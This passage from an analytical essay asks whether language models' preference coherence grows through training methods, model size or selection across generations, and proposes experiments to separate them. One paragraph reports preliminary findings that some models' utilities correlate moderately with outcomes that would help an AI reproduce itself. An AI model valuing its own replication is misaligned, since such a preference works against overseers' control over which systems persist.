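Language models can also have several parents. Developers may train a model on the outputs of several others or *merge* models by averaging their weights. Gilestro found that extra parents don't help a child model if it learns from a blend of everything they produce, but do help if each parent passes on its strongest abilities intact.

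A child model that learns the average of its parents' answers can have incoherent preferences even if each parent's are coherent. Suppose one parent ranks kayak over mug over pencil, another ranks mug over pencil over kayak, and a third ranks pencil over kayak over mug. Two-thirds of the time, the child would prefer the kayak to the mug, the mug to the pencil, and the pencil to the kayak, which is a cycle. How much coherence a child inherits may therefore depend on whether its parents agree with one another, as well as on how coherent each of them is.

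### When the recipe is the parent

A developer who trains a new model from scratch may still reuse a data set, a model design or a training method, all of which Hendrycks counts as inheritance. Bhatia and colleagues found that models moved towards the views most common in their fine-tuning data, which is some evidence that reused data carries values from one model to the next. They didn't study whether it also passes on coherence.

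When developers reuse methods, it is unclear what counts as a new model's parent. Suppose half of all developers use a recipe that produces models with coherence 0.80, and half use one that produces 0.90. The second recipe makes better products, so a year later three-quarters of developers use it. Average coherence has risen from 0.85 to 0.875, even though neither recipe has changed and every model was trained from scratch.

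Whether the same events look like selection or training depends on what we treat as the parents. If the parents are recipes, the whole rise of 0.025 comes from selection, because the second recipe was copied more often. If they are last year's models, a developer who switched recipes appears to have improved coherence through training. Since we count methods as part of a lineage here, a recipe that spreads because its models succeed is selected across generations, but the coherence itself arises each time a developer uses the recipe.

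### Has anyone measured the heritability of coherence?

A brief search found no study that measured the heritability of preference coherence. The studies of inheritance cover labels such as licence and task, single preferences such as a liking for owls, and political leanings. Graham and colleagues measured consistency in several successors of GPT-4.1, but because these all share one parent, the results can't show whether differences between parents predict differences between successors.

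To measure the heritability of coherence, researchers would need several parent models that differ in coherence. They would train several successors from each parent in the same way, then give parents and successors the same preference test. If parents with coherence 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 had successors averaging 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, the heritability would be 0.5, because each 0.10 difference between parents becomes a 0.05 difference between their successors' averages.

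The successors must all be trained the same way. A developer who writes careful post-training data for one model will probably do so for the next, so the two models could be equally coherent even if nothing passed between them. The result would also apply only to one channel, since copying weights might pass on coherence much better than training on outputs does. Researchers studying copied weights could use the family trees that Laufer and colleagues published to help find suitable parents.

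## Can the existing data separate training effects from selection across generations?

Nobody seems to have measured the heritability of coherence, so the available evidence comes from comparing released models. If a large model is more coherent than a small one built by the same method, selection between them can't explain the difference. But in most published samples, larger models tend to be newer, and newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides size.

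Suppose four models have the following held-out accuracy:

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 70% | 80% |
| New | 80% | 90% |

Size adds 10 points in both generations, and a newer method adds 10 points at both sizes. Researchers who test only the old small model and the new large one will find a gap of 20 points. If they rank the models by size, they will attribute all 20 points to size, which is twice its real effect.

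A bigger sample doesn't help if the large models in it are still mostly new. Suppose three of ten small models are new, and seven of ten large ones. The small models then average 73% and the large ones 87%, a gap of 14 points. When the two effects simply add up, as they do here,

apparent effect of size = real effect of size + effect of generation × (share of new models among the large − share of new models among the small)

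which gives 10 + 10 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 14.

The error can also hide an effect of size. The old large model and the new small one both score 80%, so comparing only these two would suggest that size has no effect. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ministral 3B scores almost as high on strict monotonicity as Llama 3.1 8B, which is more than twice its size. But Mistral released Ministral 3B in December 2025, well over a year after Meta released Llama 3.1.

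Several other things vary with size in the published samples:

- **Developer.** Some companies appear only with large models, so a company's habits can look like an effect of size.
- **Data.** Newer models generally learn from larger data sets, as *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) points out in its comparison of 12 models.
- **Post-training.** Each developer has its own way of training on human ratings, and changes it between generations.
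- **Distillation.** Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, but have no larger model of their own to teach the largest.

Researchers can try to remove the effect of release date statistically. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, the rank correlation of preference cycles in the question data is −0.65 with capability and −0.57 with release date. The paper doesn't give the rank correlation between capability and release date, but it lies between 0.75 and 0.97. With the lower figure, the correlation between capability and cycles among models of the same age is

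(−0.65 − 0.75 × (−0.57)) / √((1 − 0.75²)(1 − 0.57²)) = −0.41

With 0.9 instead of 0.75, the partial correlation is −0.38. With 20 models, it would have to be about −0.46 or stronger to be statistically significant, so these data can't establish that capability matters once we allow for release date.

### Sizes within one release

A better approach is to compare models of different sizes from the same developer and release. The open models that Mazeika and colleagues list include several such groups.

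| Release | Sizes in billions of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 1.8, 4, 7, 14, 32, 72, 110 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32, 72 |
| Llama 2 | 7, 13, 70 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70, 405 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 |
| OLMo 2 | 7, 13 |

The only other open model is Llama 3.3 70B. The 28 models form 378 pairs, but only 53 of these consist of two sizes from the same release. A correlation across all the models therefore mostly reflects comparisons between models that differ in more than size.

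The two Qwen releases are especially useful because they share four sizes: 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. These eight models expand the invented table above. Comparing sizes within each release would estimate the effect of size, and comparing the two releases at each size would estimate that of generation. Mazeika and colleagues give no separate figures for the Qwen models in the text, but the models are open and they have published their code and data, so someone else could make these comparisons.

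A simpler design needs only three models per family. *Behavioral Economics of AI* uses each family's best recent model, a smaller version of it and its predecessor. In the invented example, these are the new large, new small and old large models, and comparing them would correctly give 10 points for size and 10 for generation. Without the old small model, researchers can't check whether size had the same effect in the older generation. According to the paper, the smaller version may also differ from the larger one in architecture, so comparing the two may not isolate the effect of size.

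### What the 2026 samples allow

Chawla and colleagues chose seven models to cover a range of families, sizes and post-training styles. Two developers have two models each in the sample, but in both cases the larger model is also newer, so no pair isolates the effect of size. Gemma 4 31B is a generation later than Gemma 3 12B, and Qwen 3.6 35B is later than Qwen 2.5 14B.

The 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences* include one pair with the same version number, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, but this pair can't isolate the effect of size either because only Opus ran with reasoning. The sample is better for comparing generations because it has three pairs of successive models from the same product line with the same reasoning setting. The paper shows their cycle rates only in charts, but its table of position bias, which causes some of the cycles, allows a rough comparison. The table's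 figures, converted into probabilities, show how often each model would pick its favoured position if two options were equally good.

| Older and newer model | Questions | Work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash | 76% and 55% | 88% and 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | 82% and 84% | 98% and 76% |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 52% and 59% | 60% and 61% |

Position bias falls clearly in two of the six comparisons. In the other four, the change is small enough to be measurement error. A new generation therefore doesn't reliably reduce this source of contradictions, at least in these three product lines.

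*Incoherent Values?* compares several sizes from one release only for GPT-5.4, and the effect of size there depends on the measure. It also depends on the measure in Buchanan and Foster's three pairs of models choosing between investments. Of the published results, these come closest to isolating size, and they don't show a general rise in coherence.

Comparisons within one developer's models can also mislead. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked models for one-word answers, such as the name of a language or a dance, and measured how unusual the answers were. Across 58 models from six developers, later models gave less unusual answers than earlier ones from the same developer, with a correlation of −0.27. Comparing small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships shrank the correlation to −0.12, which is compatible with no trend. Part of the apparent change may therefore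 have come from a changing mix of model sizes.

### When small models learn from large ones

Distillation can make the effect of size look smaller than it is. Suppose a small model trained from scratch would score 70% and a large one 90%. If the developer trains the small model on the large one's answers and this raises its score to 80%, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10.

This problem affects some of the groups in Mazeika and colleagues' list. Google trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 by distillation, but not the 27B version. Meta used outputs from larger Llama 3.1 models to train Llama 3.2 1B and 3B.

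*Incoherent Values?* acknowledges that distillation makes it hard to determine the effect of scale. A student could even become more coherent than its teacher, as the paper suggests GPT-5.4 Mini may have, if it learned only the teacher's most common answers. For example, if 80% of a teacher's answers follow its preference ordering, the student could follow that ordering almost every time. The paper did not test this, and OpenAI has not published enough about GPT-5.4 Mini to confirm it.

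A distilled model may also be coherent only because its teacher was, so it can't show what training alone would produce without the influence of other language models.

### Improvement without selection

Finding that newer models of the same size are more coherent would not show selection. Suppose five developers each have a model that scores 80% on coherence. All five switch to the same cleaner data set, and each one's next model scores 90%. Every model has exactly one successor, so the covariance term in the Price equation, which measures selection, is zero. The whole rise comes from better data.

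Post-training can also have large effects, and they don't always make a model steadier. *The One-Word Census* asked two versions of DeepSeek's V3 model each question eight times. The March 2025 version, V3-0324, gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of 96 categories, while V3.2, released later that year, did so in only 7.

Two generations are also too few to establish a trend. *Agentic Performance at the Edge* (2026) tested small open models on IT tasks. Microsoft's Phi 3.5 scored close to 0%, while Phi-4 Mini, with the same 3.8 billion parameters, did far better. Comparing only these two models would show a huge gain, much of it due to Phi 3.5's failure.

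To detect selection, researchers need data on the candidate models that developers rejected. If developers tend to drop less coherent candidates, the models they build on will be more coherent than the average candidate. Published samples consist almost entirely of released models, so researchers can't use them to measure this difference.

Choosing the best of several training runs can look like an effect of size. Suppose models of every size average 80% on a coherence test, with a standard deviation of 2 points between training runs. A developer who trains ten versions of a large model and keeps the best can expect it to score about 83%. If the developer trains only one small model, the large one will look about 3 points more coherent on average, even though size has no effect. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026), a study of proactive AI agents, used one training recipe at three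 sizes because comparing the best model of each size "would attribute a selection effect to scale".

Hugging Face records how many models derive from each model, which could partly make up for the missing data. Researchers could measure the coherence of a few hundred models of similar size and age, then check whether the more coherent ones have more descendants. However, popularity has many other causes. For example, the model with the most direct descendants in Laufer and colleagues' data is FLUX.1-dev, an image generator.

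Laufer and colleagues suggest that models change in response to pressures such as a strong market for English. But a developer who adapts a multilingual model for English-speaking customers changes it by design. Selection would occur if English-only models had more descendants than multilingual ones.

### Would a rise with size make selection unnecessary?

Suppose researchers did show that coherence rises with size whenever the method stays the same. It would be tempting to argue as follows:

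1. With a fixed method, larger models are more coherent.
2. Released models have become larger.
3. Selection is therefore unnecessary to explain the rise in coherence.

This argument counts against the idea that coherence rose because developers favoured coherent models as such. If coherence under a fixed method rises from 70% at the size of early models to 90% at the size of current ones, and released models show the same rise, size explains the whole increase without such selection. If size accounts for only 10 of the 20 points, something else must explain the other 10.

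The argument doesn't explain why developers use that method. Suppose they once tried two methods. With the first, coherence rose from 70% to 90% as models grew, and with the second it stayed at 70%. The first also produced better assistants, so developers kept it. Coherence now rises with size whenever they train models, but only because they chose that method. Similarly, a sweet pea grows from its seed without any selection, but breeders' past choices explain why the seed produces that plant.

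How much selection across generations matters depends on how many training methods would make larger models' preferences more coherent. If almost any sensible method would, it makes little difference which ones developers kept.

Selecting models for capability could also have made later generations more coherent, because the two traits are correlated. That would help explain why developers now build such coherent models, but not why a capable model is coherent, since a model of the same size, trained the same way, would be just as coherent without any predecessors.

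Even if model size turned out to have no effect, we couldn't conclude that selection caused the rise in coherence, because better data or post-training could also explain it.

### What selection could still add

Even if training produces most of the coherence, selection could remove some of the remaining contradictions, and it should mainly remove those that affect a model's work. A coding assistant that keeps switching between two designs will lose customers, but one that prefers a kayak to a mug, a mug to a pencil and a pencil to a kayak probably won't.

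If this kind of selection were strong, we might expect coherence to rise most clearly in choices related to paid work. *AI Revealed Preferences* instead found that preference cycles fell more clearly for questions than for work tasks. This is only weak evidence against such selection, because the work tasks also had longer descriptions, which may have increased position bias.

The remaining contradictions may also be in areas where customers disagree about what they want. In *Incoherent Values?*, models without reasoning averaged 68% on strict monotonicity for outcomes about life and species, but only 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. The researchers suggest that the training text contains more disagreement about the last two. However, these averages come from four ladders for life and species, three for personal freedom and just one for religion.

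Selection could also change what models value without making them more coherent. Suppose two models have equally coherent preferences, but one ranks honesty above pleasing the user and the other does the opposite. If customers prefer the second, its values will spread while average coherence stays the same.

Mazeika and colleagues looked for one kind of value that selection might favour. They scored outcomes by how much they would help an AI to reproduce and how similar the copies would be to it, then correlated these scores with each model's utilities. The correlations were moderate, and above 50% for some models. They call this work preliminary, and it can't show that selection produced these values because they didn't check whether models with higher correlations had more successors.

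### A study that could decide

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train models themselves. They would need to vary size and method independently:

- **One method at several sizes.** They could train models with 1, 4 and 16 billion parameters on the same data, with the same post-training.
- **Several generations of method at one size.** They could rebuild the methods of 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026 at 4 billion parameters, including some that developers tried and dropped.
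- **Checkpoints within each run.** They could repeat the preference test throughout pre-training and after each step of post-training.
- **No distillation.** They could use text from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and examples written by people.
- **The same measures throughout.** They could report cycles, held-out accuracy and decisiveness for every model, along with how often its answer changes when the options swap places.

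Each combination would need several runs, because chance makes some models more coherent than others. With a standard deviation of 2 points and three runs per combination, the standard error of a difference between two averages is 2 × √(2/3), or about 1.6 points. Three runs would therefore be enough to detect a 10-point effect, but not a 2-point one.

Distillation would be hard to exclude from recent methods, which often rely on text written by other models. Replacing that text would change the method, so researchers might have to run each method both with and without the model-written text.

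Researchers have already carried out parts of this design. Liu and colleagues trained 297 versions of Llama 3.1 8B with different post-training stages and data mixtures, which shows that researchers can vary the training method many times at one model size. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) followed several model families through their checkpoints and measured how much the models gave in to user pressure and which questions had the largest effect.

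That study shows why the preference test should record each model's ranking as well as its number of cycles. Scores for how closely a checkpoint's pattern across questions matches the final model's run from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (a perfect match). Pre-training checkpoints scored at most 0.15, even where the models already gave in a great deal. On one post-training path for OLMo 3 7B, the score reached 0.53 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.92 after preference optimisation. Coherence could develop similarly, with few cycles early on but a ranking that later changes completely.

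The explanations predict different results:

| Main cause of the rise | One method at larger sizes | Newer methods at one size | Dropped methods at the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Coherence rises about as much as in released models | Little change | About as coherent as the methods developers kept |
| Better methods by design | Little change | Coherence rises | About as coherent as kept methods from the same year |
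| Selection among methods | Little change | Coherence rises | Less coherent than kept methods from the same year |

If the methods developers kept did produce models with more coherent preferences, researchers would still have to compare those methods with dropped ones that produced equally capable models. If the difference then disappeared, that would mean developers had selected for capability, and coherence came with it.

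A further experiment could measure the effect of selection directly. Researchers would start two sets of lineages from the same models and train every successor in the same way. In one set, they would build each generation on the model with the best benchmark score, and in the other, on a model picked at random. Training would add the same gains to both sets, so if the first became reliably more coherent than the second over five generations, selection would be the cause.
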